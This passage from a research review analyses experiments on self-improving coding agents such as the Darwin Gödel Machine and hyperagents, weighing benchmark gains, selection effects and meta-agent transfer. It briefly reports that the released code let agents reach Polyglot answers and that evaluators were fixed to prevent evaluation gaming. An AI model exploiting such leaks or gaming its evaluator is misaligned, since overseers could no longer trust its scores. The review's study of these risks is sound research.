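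Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *The Resolution Hypothesis* that such a lead proves little. They tested seven other methods for improving agents' prompts, memories and code, with 1,030 runs in all. Confirming a lead of 3.4 points, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead on both benchmarks, would take them 5 to 23 runs of each method, depending on the benchmark.

A later comparison gave a similar result. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran both systems three times on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The Huxley-Gödel Machine averaged 88.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7%, a difference of one task. In a single run of each with another language model, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 48.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 50.0%. The saving in time was much clearer, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine took 15.7 hours in the three-run comparison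 and the Darwin Gödel Machine took 43.2.

Wang and colleagues also ran a larger search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 tests. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks that the search had not used, from a related benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading hand-designed agent, with the same model. With the larger GPT-5, the new agent scored 57.3% on all 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, against 56.7% for the best officially checked hand-designed agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues call this "human-level" agent design, based on the leaderboard of September 2025.

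Transfer to less similar tasks has been weaker. The agents that Ren, Rong and colleagues developed on SWE-bench Pro with the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained only 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 0.7 on Polyglot.

### Whether an edit fixes the failure behind it

Even if a system chooses better parents, those parents may not write better edits. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) examines the edits using the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. For each edit, the logs contain the parent, the failed task that prompted the edit, and the child's results.

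For each edit, He calculates a quantity called directedness:

directedness = (1 if the child solves the failed task that prompted the edit, otherwise 0) − (share of the parent's other failed tasks that the child solves)

Suppose a parent agent failed 21 tasks and the system used one of them to prompt an edit. If the child solves that task and four of the other 20, directedness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the child solves four of the others but not that task, directedness is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The average over many edits shows whether seeing a particular failure makes the system more likely to fix it.

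The test is fair because the system chose the failed task at random. If it had chosen the easiest failures, children would have solved those more often even if the editor had ignored them. A randomly chosen failure is on average no easier than the others, so the two rates should match unless the feedback has an effect. Both rates also come from the same child, so a generally good or bad child does not distort the comparison. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

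Across six runs, 145 edits were suitable for the test. The child agents solved the task that prompted the edit in 8.3% of cases and the parent's other failed tasks in 11.6%. The difference of −3.3 points has a 95% confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.0, so there is no sign that edits helped more with the tasks that prompted them than with the other failed tasks. The test would have detected an advantage of eight points about nine times out of ten, but it could have missed a smaller one.

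The edits can still be useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine instructs o1, the model that diagnoses failures, to propose general improvements, and the agent that writes the code never receives the failed task. In one run, three different failures in two projects led to the same proposal, which was to let the editor change a range of lines instead of a whole file. Such a change may help equally with every failure, in which case its directedness is zero.

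The effect on the total score is harder to explain away. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about seven of the 58 tasks that both parent and child had attempted, and broke about six. The average gain was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

He also checked whether better parents made better edits, and found no evidence that they did. The gain from an edit fell slightly as the parent's score rose, though this could be chance. He measured the parent's quality on one half of the tasks and the gain on the other half, to stop lucky scores from distorting the result. The average gain also shrank over the generations. But better parents have harder tasks left to solve, which could hide an improvement in their editing.

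### How scores can rise when the average edit does nothing

A system can make steady progress even if its edits have no benefit on average. Suppose half the edits raise an agent's score by six percentage points and half lower it by six. A system that keeps branching from its best agents can go from 20% to 50% with five good edits along one branch, while the bad edits stay on branches it rarely uses.

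He simulated the three SWE-bench runs on this assumption. Each simulated edit had a random effect with an average of zero. He took the spread of the effects and the share of working children from the real runs, estimated the noise in the test scores from them, and used the system's actual rules for choosing parents. After 2,000 simulations of each version, the best scores looked like this:

| Version | Real run | Simulated median | Middle 90% of simulations |
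|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37–0.65 |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.31–0.59 |
| No archive | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23–0.27 |

So selection alone can produce the observed rise. The simulation also weakens the main evidence for a feedback loop, which is the full system's 11-point lead over the version with a fixed editor. The simulated ranges for those two versions overlap so much that a gap this size between single runs could easily be luck.

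That doesn't prove that selection was the only cause. The simulation uses figures from the runs it is meant to explain, and its ranges are wide enough to fit other explanations. One is that edits have a small positive effect on average. The run without an archive puts a rough limit on the size of that effect, because every working child replaced its parent, whatever its score. That run started at 20% and never got above 23.3% in 80 rounds. He calculates that an average gain of more than about half a point per edit would probably have taken it higher, but a smaller gain could have gone undetected.

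The real system may also be less random than the simulated one. Zhang and colleagues' three runs on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, while the simulated SWE-bench runs varied several times as much. Three runs on a different benchmark are weak evidence, but they suggest that something makes progress more reliable than blind variation would.

Newer language models may also write better edits. Ren, Rong and colleagues began one run with an agent that solved 60% of its tasks, then made seven separate edits to it. Six of the edited agents scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. Even including the failure, their average was clearly higher than the original's score. The starting agent had obvious weaknesses to fix, so later edits may not do as well.

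Selection works only if the differences between edits are large compared with the noise in the tests. In He's simulation, the spread between edits was 6.4 points and the noise was 2.3 points. The smaller changes that Zeng and colleagues studied on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, were much harder to tell apart. When they picked the better of two sets of written instructions for an agent by running each once, they were right 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. With two of the methods, scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the search, but when the researchers retested the same agents, the changes were between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

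### More children that work

Self-editing did have one clear benefit in the logs, a larger share of working children. By He's count, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working child with self-editing, against 33% with the fixed editor. The shares were almost equal in the first half of each run, at 43% and 42%. In the second half, the share rose to 55% with self-editing and fell to 23% with the fixed editor. On Polyglot, the shares for the whole run were 75% with self-editing and 23% with the fixed editor.

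The fixed editor did worse as the agents it edited became less like it. One likely reason is that it always had to overwrite whole files, while agents that edited themselves could use the better tools they had already built.

This is a limited kind of recursive improvement, since later agents produced more working children from the same number of attempts. It also helps explain the simulated results. He gave the edits in both versions an average effect of zero and almost the same spread, so the seven-point gap between the medians must come mostly from the share of working children. But a system that starts with 43% of its children working can at most multiply their number by about 2.3, and this increase doesn't make the children themselves better.

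Ren, Rong and colleagues' own method shows how much basic reliability matters. It makes several edits to the same agent, reads the code and combines the changes that fit together. It checks that the new agents' code runs properly but never scores them on tasks. The method raised the average score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6%, close to the results of the two Gödel machines. Without the checks, the score ended at 59.4%.

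### Experiments in which feedback helped

He also ran controlled experiments in which the editor saw the failure directly, along with the correct answer. In one, the small language model Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions using a short set of instructions, then rewrote the instructions after seeing one of its failures, picked at random. The new version fixed that failure 51.9% of the time and the other failures 27.4%, so the feedback clearly influenced the edit.

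Yet the total score fell by 19 points on average. A typical rewrite fixed about 10 answers and broke about 44. The worst losses came from rewrites that changed a line about keeping answers short and in a fixed format. Marking more leniently and allowing longer answers recovered about half of the loss.

The results were better when many failures had the same cause. He added faulty rules to the instructions, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten. The rewrites now fixed the failure the model had seen in 60.7% of cases and other failures in 24.4%, and the score rose by 5.4 points. But the model was poor at diagnosing its mistakes. Another faulty rule told it to write counts as words, so it lost marks for answering "five" instead of "5". In half of these cases the model concluded that it had failed to follow the rule, and none of its 12 rewrites fixed the problem.

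A second experiment kept the target question the same and varied the feedback. Qwen3-4B fixed the target 20 points more often after seeing its own failure on that question than after seeing a failure on a similar one. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points and could be due to chance. This time the editor could not change the answer format, and the heavy losses disappeared. But on held-out questions, Qwen3-4B improved almost exclusively when its instructions had contained a faulty rule.

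He also tested an agent that wrote short programs to answer questions about a shop's orders. A different failure of the same type was as useful to the editor as the target failure, because both usually had the same cause. Some of these causes were the agent's own mistakes, such as comparing dollars with cents, rather than errors He had planted. Fixing them raised the held-out score by 9.8 points, although He had told the editor which part of the code to change.

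If shared causes make an edit worthwhile, an editor should do better when it can compare several attempts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. They kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents, but often showed the editor two attempts instead of one, either by the same agent on different tasks or by different agents on the same task. With the same number of edits and tests, their system scored 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.2% on Polyglot, compared with 73.3% and 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On tasks from SWE-bench Pro, their Polyglot agent scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent. Liu and colleagues ran few repeats, so the exact margins are uncertain, but the lead on Polyglot is much larger than any gain from changing how the system chooses parents.

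## How hyperagents work and how they performed

The agents described so far edit code to get better at writing code, so a gain in programming skill can help with the next edit, though the evidence that it does is thin. Most other tasks lack this link. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poems but does not become better at changing its own code. Jenny Zhang also led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the new system extends to tasks of any kind.

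### The limits of a fixed improver

Using the Darwin Gödel Machine to review research papers would require one agent to review the papers and a separate coding agent to edit the reviewer and itself. The score would measure only the reviewer, so a high-scoring parent could have a poor coding agent. The diagnosis step would also be unsuited to the task, because its prompt is about improving an agent's coding.

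Adding another agent to improve the coding agent would still leave the top level fixed, because a person would have to write that agent too, and it would stay as written unless yet another agent improved it. The same is true for any number of levels.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, had already argued that improvement loops designed by people do not scale with the agents' abilities. They expect these loops to have trouble when the tasks change. For example, training a model on its own correct answers works for reasoning problems but may fail for fine motor skills. They also expect agents to become too capable for their loops. If an agent checks its own answers, the loop stops being useful once the agent is better at producing answers than at checking them.

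Liu and van der Schaar's evidence is weaker than their argument. They point to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and chooses what to learn next. It did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum, but its method of learning each skill never changed. They call such observations preliminary. Their argument shows only that a fixed loop can become a bottleneck, and an agent that may rewrite the loop could just as well make it worse. They warn that an agent in sole charge of its own learning could get stuck or drift away from human values. They would rather have people and the agent share the job, for instance by letting people set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them.

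### One program that can edit its own editor

A hyperagent is one editable program that contains both a task agent and a meta agent. The meta agent can change any code in the program, including its own, so no further level is needed. (An earlier system for software engineering is also called HyperAgent, but it is unrelated.)

Zhang and colleagues made the first hyperagent very simple. Its task agent calls the language model once, with a prompt that contains the task and asks for an answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Its meta agent has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The meta agent's whole prompt is an instruction to modify any part of the codebase at a given location. The program also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left, but the starting prompt mentions neither.

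The rest of the system works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine, with a similar archive, choice of parents and tests in stages. The main change is that the parent's meta agent produces a child by editing a copy of the whole program, and it can look at all earlier agents and their results on the training tasks. The system then scores only the child's task agent.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the editing step amounts to

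child = parent.modify(parent, instruction)

where a fixed procedure writes the instruction. For hyperagents it is

child = parent.modify(parent, archive)

so the parent itself decides what to change, and its way of deciding is part of the code it can edit.

Suppose a meta agent adds a step to its own code that reads the latest test results before each edit. The resulting child scores about the same, because its task agent is unchanged. But if the system later picks that child as a parent, the child will use the new step when it makes its own edits. The system thus rewards a better meta agent only indirectly, through its descendants' scores.

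### What the agents can and cannot change

The agents can change almost everything in the scaffold of both the task agent and the meta agent, including prompts, tools, memory, error handling, the code that reads the model's answers, and the number and order of model calls. They cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts for safety, to prevent evaluation gaming and to keep the runs comparable.

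In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the agents soon wrote versions of a well-known formula that adds a bonus to the score of any agent with few children. The average test score on the experiment's two tasks, paper review and robot rewards, was 0.491 with the agents' rules, 0.428 with random choice and 0.532 with the researchers' handwritten rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment shows that agents can write a sensible rule, but not that their rule works better than random choice.

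The fixed parts may also limit how much the system can improve. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the unchanging tasks and scoring may be the reason. Other researchers have started to let such parts change. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators change along with the agents, and Escher-Loop, in which the benchmark changes.

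### Programming exercises

Zhang and colleagues first ran the system on Polyglot, with the same language models and the same 80 rounds as the Darwin Gödel Machine. On the full benchmark, most of whose exercises the search had not used, the median score over five runs rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (95% confidence interval 0.231 to 0.280). On the 50 exercises that guided the search, it rose from 0.140 to 0.340 (0.300 to 0.380).

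With only five runs, an interval of this kind in practice extends from the worst result to the best, so all five runs ended below the 0.307 that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached on the full benchmark. But the hyperagents started lower and gained slightly more, 18 points compared with 16.5. Zhang and colleagues call the two systems comparable, which seems fair because only the Darwin Gödel Machine has a diagnosis step written for programming.

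The same flaw affects both systems. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that the released code let agents access the answers to Polyglot-style tasks. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this, but the older models used in these runs may not have exploited the flaw.

### Paper review and robot rewards

The more important tests are outside programming. In paper review, the agent reads the full text of a machine learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. The system uses 100 papers for training and another 100 for choosing parent agents, and Zhang and colleagues held out a third set of 100 for testing. OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the papers, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 edits the agents.

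In the robot task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does both jobs. The agent writes a reward function, a short program that scores a robot's behaviour from moment to moment. A standard learning algorithm then trains a simulated four-legged robot to earn as much of this reward as possible. The agent's score depends on how well the trained robot does.

During the search, the agent writes rewards that should make the robot walk forward at a set speed. In the held-out test, it has to write a reward that makes the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The obvious reward, torso height, only trains the robot to stand as tall as it can. Jumping gets the torso higher, but the robot has to crouch first, so a good reward function must encourage a movement that briefly lowers the torso.

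Each run covered both tasks at once and lasted 100 rounds. The table gives the median test scores of five runs, with the confidence intervals in brackets:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| The starting meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive, always edit the latest agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
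| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The paper review score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but about 0.5 of that gain came from returning valid answers at all. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its verdict in the format the evaluator required, so every answer counted as wrong. A later version that accepted almost every paper was right 49% of the time, so only the remaining 0.2 of the gain reflects better judgement.

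The fairer comparison is with the human-designed reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers automatically. That reviewer scored 0.630. The median hyperagent run beat it by eight papers out of 100, but the worst run fell below it. Chance alone can move a score on 100 papers by four or five points, so the lead is plausible but not certain. The score also measures how often a reviewer agrees with past decisions, not how good its reviews are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the model had memorised some of the published decisions.

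The lead in the robot task is smaller but more consistent. All five runs beat 0.348, the score of the reward function that rewards only height. Zhang and colleagues report that the hyperagents' reward functions almost always made the robot jump. The agents had seen only the walking task during the search, so something they learned about writing rewards carried over to a different movement, though this result covers only one robot and one test task.

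### What the comparisons show

The table includes two reduced versions of the system, one without self-editing and one without the archive. On both tasks, the full system's worst run beat the best run of either reduced version. If two methods were equally good, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five runs of the first would beat all five runs of the second. This is much stronger evidence than the single runs behind most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparisons.

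The size of the gap is harder to interpret, especially in paper review. Since accepting every paper would score about 0.5, a score of zero almost certainly means that the agent still had the formatting problem. With the starting meta agent, not even the best run really solved it in 100 rounds, probably because the starting prompt never tells the model to look at the test results, or even mentions that they exist. A person could have fixed that by adding one sentence. The experiment therefore shows that hyperagents can improve on a very poor meta agent, but not that they would improve on a good one.

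This problem affects the robot task less, because the starting agent sometimes wrote a reward function that worked. On that task, the starting meta agent reached 0.213 and the full system reached 0.372. The first hyperagent could already replace single passages and undo its edits, so having to overwrite whole files cannot explain this gap. That limitation may be why a fixed editor fell behind in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

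The Darwin Gödel Machine customized by hand is a stronger baseline. The original version did badly on both tasks because its diagnosis prompt dealt only with programming. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompt so that the model also received the task agent's code and a report of its results, and could propose changes to that agent. This raised the median score from 0.0 to 0.590 in paper review and from 0.0 to 0.348 in the robot task. A robot earns 0.348 by standing tall, and the customized system often did no better.

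The hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. With five runs each, the hyperagents may have a real advantage or none at all. They did at least about as well without anyone adapting the improvement process to the task, which matters most to someone who wants to use one system on many kinds of work.

The comparisons match the number of rounds but not the amount of computing, and an evolved agent may make more model calls per round than a simple one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 100 rounds on the two tasks use about 84 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), including 33 million for editing. They leave a comparison with equal computing to future work. The results could differ, since *Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which automatic changes to a scaffold did not consistently beat using more computing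 on each answer.

### What the agents built

In paper review, the agents first tried changing the reviewer's attitude. Version 39 instructed the model to be "rigorous and critical" and to reject papers by default, but this was unreliable. Version 54 concluded that a language model needs a structured process rather than instructions about its attitude, so it made the reviewer go through a checklist of weaknesses and then apply a rule, such as rejecting any paper with one critical flaw or two significant ones.

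In the robot task, the biggest advance was documentation. The reward functions had often crashed because the model used variables that the simulator didn't have. Version 8 added a list of the available variables and advice on designing rewards, and the crashes stopped. Later versions added worked examples and typical values.

These changes affect only the task agent. The agents also changed the way they made edits:

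- One meta agent wrote a function that reads the ten latest result files, works out the success rate and puts it into the meta agent's own prompt.
- Another adjusted its plans to the number of rounds left. With more than five to go it considered fundamental changes, and near the end it kept to small, safe ones.
- Some kept a record of scores and compared the average of the last five versions with that of the five before.
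- Some kept written notes on what had worked, what had failed and what to try next.

These are ordinary engineering practices, much like the tools that the Darwin Gödel Machine built, and a language model's training data no doubt includes many descriptions of them. Still, the agents added them without being asked, to a program whose only instruction was to modify its code.

The most interesting code the agents added checks for bias by counting how often each verdict occurs and raising a warning when one dominates. At one point the reviewer accepted 99% of papers and judged only 49% of them correctly, no better than chance. The warning went into the meta agent's prompt, and after a correction the verdicts became more balanced and accuracy rose to 63%. About half the papers had actually been accepted, so a more even mix of verdicts would not have raised accuracy by itself. The reviewer must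 also have become better at telling accepted papers from rejected ones.

The check did not solve the problem for good. According to the agents' notes, version 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but accepted only a quarter of them. Version 64 accepted about half and was right 61% of the time. Version 66 accepted 94%, and its accuracy fell to 52%. In the notes, the agents attributed the drop to phrases such as "critical yet fair", which had made the reviewer too lenient, and proposed clear grounds for rejection in the next version. This diagnosis is sensible and shows how the notes could help later edits, but an agent with both the notes and the check could still make a bad edit.

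### An outside test on games

The logs contain many edits to the meta agent, but that may depend on the setting. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran hyperagents on six games and compared each improved agent with its starting version. On new rounds of the same game, the score rose in five of the six, but the gains were very uneven. The score rose from 0.597 to 1.433 in a combat game and fell from 0.100 to 0.085 in Hero. The agents also improved on harder rounds in five of the six games. But on a different game that required the same main skill, they beat their starting versions in only two of six cases.

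Across the six games, the final agents retained 345 changes, according to a language model that sorted them. None of these altered the meta agent or the improvement process, although the agents could edit the whole program. In this test, the hyperagents behaved like ordinary agents with a fixed improver. One possible reason is that the benchmark scored new versions on the same task that had prompted the change, and a better meta agent does not raise that score.

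Xu and colleagues then applied the same method to an existing agent, DeepSeek Harness, and explicitly allowed changes to the improver. This time, 20% to 45% of the retained changes were to the improver, depending on the language model. In the combat game, the original agent scored 0.751. It reached 1.207 with the improver fixed and 1.326 when the improver could change too. About four-fifths of the gain therefore did not require changing the improver, though this is a single game and the remaining difference could be chance.

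## Whether hyperagents got better at improving

A hyperagent run can end with a better task agent even if its meta agent never improves, because a hundred random edits may include a few good ones. The comparison with a fixed meta agent suggests that chance doesn't fully explain the improvement, but it covers whole runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the meta agents separately. They gave the initial meta agent and later ones the same kind of job and the same number of attempts, then compared the gains.

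### A score for meta agents

They call their measure improvement@k, or imp@k. It needs a meta agent M, a task agent A and a task. M may produce up to k new task agents, starting from A and branching from any of the results. The new agent with the highest validation score then takes the held-out test, and

imp@k = (test score of that agent) − (test score of A)

Suppose A scores 0.40 on the test. If the best agent M produces in 50 attempts scores 0.55, M has an imp@50 of 0.15. If another meta agent's best result from A in 50 attempts is 0.46, its imp@50 is 0.06.

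M stays frozen during the measurement, so the same meta agent makes all k edits. Without this rule, a poor meta agent that happened to rewrite itself well in round 3 would get credit for its replacement's work. But freezing M also means that imp@k measures only how well M improves task agents, not how well it improves meta agents, which is the skill that recursion depends on. A high imp@k for a late meta agent shows that past self-modification helped, but it doesn't show that the next round will.

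The result also depends heavily on A. A task agent with one glaring fault leaves far more to gain than a good one does.

### From paper review and robots to mathematics

Zhang and colleagues had excluded one task from all the earlier runs, which was grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines. It has to match a human expert's grade, which is 0 points for an incorrect solution, 1 for a partly correct one, 6 for an almost correct one and 7 for a correct one.

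The experiment used one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards. The one chosen from each run was the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it the most, with gains that took many generations counting for less. This choice used only results from the old tasks. Each hyperagent's meta agent then had 50 rounds to turn its own task agent into a grader.

The transferred task agents scored 0.0 at first, and the best graders made from them scored 0.630. The imp@50 was therefore 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the initial meta agent. The worst transferred run reached 0.540, far above the initial meta agent's best run at 0.130.

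Agents from the hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of 0.0 on the same task. Nobody seems to have adapted that system's diagnosis step to grading, which may explain the score better than any weakness in the agents.

To locate the benefit, Zhang and colleagues also transferred each half of the hyperagent by itself:

| Parts taken from earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
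|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The experiment is the clearest evidence so far that a system of this kind can become better at improving agents, because it held everything else constant and used a task the meta agents had never worked on.

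### What the meta agents had learned

Zhang and colleagues credit two tools that the agents had built for themselves, a performance tracker and a persistent memory. The tracker records scores and reports their trend. If the last five scores average 0.56 and the five before them 0.52, the trend is +0.04, a sign that recent edits are helping. The memory stores dated conclusions and plans that later versions of the agent can look up.

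The tracker and the memory both sound useful, but the evidence that they helped comes from reading the code and logs. Zhang and colleagues did not measure imp@50 again with either one removed, so something simpler could explain the result.

One possible explanation is the answer format. The initial grader, like the initial paper reviewer, scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format. The transferred meta agents came from runs that had already overcome this problem. A meta agent that had learned only to open the result files and check for invalid answers would have a large advantage over the initial one.

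The format problem probably accounts for about half of the gain. On the full benchmark, experts gave full marks to roughly three solutions in ten, so a grader that always awarded the full 7 points in the right format would score about 0.3. Raising that to 0.630 takes some skill at grading, or at least a better prompt. The experiment would have been more informative if both meta agents had started with a task agent that already returned valid grades.

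*FreeEvolve* (2026) showed a similar kind of transfer in another system. There, an agent plans its own series of improvements to other agents and learns from the results. The agent carried forward skill at running such a series, not knowledge of the subject.

### Whether the gains compound

If self-improvement compounds, a hyperagent that has already improved itself on other tasks should pull further ahead of a fresh one the longer both run. Zhang and colleagues tested this by continuing for 200 rounds on mathematics grading, this time with the meta agents free to rewrite themselves. The transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720), and fresh ones 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680). The difference of three solutions out of 100 is not statistically significant, but with five runs of each, only a large and consistent one could have been.

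Zhang and colleagues say these results support the possibility of compounding, and correctly note that gains become harder to make as scores rise. But the numbers fit a head start at least as well. The transferred meta agents had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds while frozen. With self-modification switched on, four times as many rounds raised the median only to 0.640, while the fresh hyperagents closed nearly all of the gap. The comparison also leaves out the transferred hyperagents' earlier work on other tasks, which lasted up to 100 rounds.

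The head start may partly reflect extra computing, since Zhang and colleagues again matched the runs only by number of rounds. They say they have not established self-accelerating improvement, and the plateau after a few hundred rounds gives no sign of it.

### Improving a grader that already worked

One experiment avoided the format problem. Zhang and colleagues combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a grader the benchmark's creators designed by hand, and ran the system for 200 rounds. The score on the 100 test solutions rose from 0.670 to 0.700. The score on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601, a gain too large to attribute to chance, but the full benchmark includes the solutions used to guide the search.

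ProofAutoGrader tended to treat solutions as all right or all wrong. The new grader recognized 43 almost correct solutions, up from 13, and 72 partly correct ones, up from 47, but it was slightly worse at recognizing fully correct solutions. The average error fell only from 0.178 to 0.175. Mistaking a 6 for a 7 is just a one-point error, so fixing many such mistakes raises the number of exact matches much more than it reduces the average error.

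So a hyperagent can improve a good program that people wrote. But Zhang and colleagues report no run in which the initial meta agent worked on ProofAutoGrader, so their results cannot show how much the meta agent's earlier self-improvement contributed.

### Rediscovering known search rules

The runs in which agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents are another test of improving the improvement process. The agents' rules did not beat the researchers' handmade one. The bonus that they gave to agents with few children had this form:

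bonus = w × √( ln(total children + 1) / (this agent's children + 1) )

Here w sets how much the system favours agents it has rarely tried. With w = 1 and 20 children in the archive, an agent with no children gets a bonus of 1.74 and one with eight gets 0.58. The formula is a variant of the upper confidence bound, a standard rule from 2002 for balancing exploration against exploitation. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some raised w by 40% whenever the scores stopped varying.

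Zhang and colleagues think these additions made the rules too complicated and too sensitive. The setup may also have contributed, because the most recently added agent chose the parents in each round, regardless of its quality. A single bad edit could therefore misdirect the next step of the search.

### Learning to predict what an edit will do

A good improver should be able to tell whether an edit will work before testing it. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) added this ability to the hyperagent code as a separate program, the forecaster. It calls a language model to predict how the edited agent will do on each task. In programming, for example, it gives the probabilities that the agent will solve the task, submit a wrong fix, submit nothing or fail to finish.

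Each round then works as follows:

1. The meta agent drafts an edit, and the forecaster predicts the new agent's score.
2. The system corrects the prediction for the forecaster's usual bias. If the result is below the parent's score, the meta agent reads the forecast and may revise the draft once.
3. The system tests the new agent, whatever the forecast, and stores the prediction with the actual results.
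4. Every five rounds, the meta agent uses these records to rewrite the forecaster. The new version takes over only if it predicts the next five edits better than the old one.

In one case, a draft left some instructions outside the quotation marks in a program file, so the code could not run. The forecaster gave an 88% chance that no task would be finished. The meta agent repaired the file, and the new agent solved 11 tasks.

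On 166 held-out programming tasks, the best agents from runs with a forecaster gained a median of 13.25 points over the initial agent, compared with 5.42 for ordinary hyperagents. But those runs used more than three times as many tokens. At equal token use, their best score so far, averaged over the run, was only 10.9% higher than that of ordinary hyperagents.

Xie and colleagues also ran versions that show where the gain came from. The table gives the average score of all the new agents on ten programming tasks, as the median of five runs:

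| Version | Average score of new agents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hyperagents | 17.0% |
| Revise every draft, without a forecast | 29.3% |
| Revise every draft, with a forecaster that learns | 36.5% |
| Revise only after a poor forecast, fixed forecaster | 28.3% |
| Revise only after a poor forecast, forecaster that learns | 29.5% |

Asking the meta agent to look at its draft again raised the average by 12 points, and forecasts added another 7. A forecaster that learned added about one point more than a fixed forecaster. The effect of learning on the best agents was also uncertain, with a confidence interval from a clear loss to a clear gain.

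The forecasts improved somewhat. On edits made after a rewrite, the new forecaster was more accurate than the old one in 19 of 28 comparisons, where chance would give 14. This measures one part of the improvement process more directly than a final score does. The gain in judging edits was modest and did not clearly lead to better agents.

Xie and colleagues then moved a forecaster from paper review and robotics to mathematics grading, with fresh task and meta agents. The median held-out score was 4 points higher than with a fresh forecaster and 8 points higher than for ordinary hyperagents. All five runs used the same forecaster, which they had picked partly because it contained few rules specific to its old tasks. Four points on 100 solutions is a small margin, but the result agrees with those from transferring meta agents. In both cases, the part that carried over was general advice about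 how to judge or make changes.

### How much the editor's ability matters

If better meta agents make much better edits, then replacing the language model behind the meta agent with a stronger one should help a lot. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, tried this on bug fixes in the programming language Go. The task agent always used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and solved 18.5% of the held-out tasks at the start. Three different models then edited its scaffold:

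| Model that wrote the edits | Held-out score |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (weak) | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (medium) | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (strong) | 35.6% |

The three gains are almost the same. On its own, this is weak evidence, because it covers only one language and one task agent. Yang and colleagues also estimate the noise in such a score at seven to nine points, so a real difference of ten points could have gone unnoticed.

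A broader test gave a similar result, though. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, had seven models edit scaffolds on three benchmarks. The gains from the best and worst editors never differed by more than 3.1 points, and the ranking changed from one benchmark to the next. On one benchmark, the small model Qwen3.5-9B produced the largest gain, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Because the gains were small, a difference of 3.1 points is not negligible. But if ability at ordinary tasks made a large difference to editing, the strong models should have ranked higher more consistently.

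Roesner and Kohno had nearly the opposite experience with the hyperagent code. In their preliminary runs, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Pro produced only empty or broken edits, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked. Yet gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B worked in the Darwin Gödel Machine after some changes to its diagnosis prompt.

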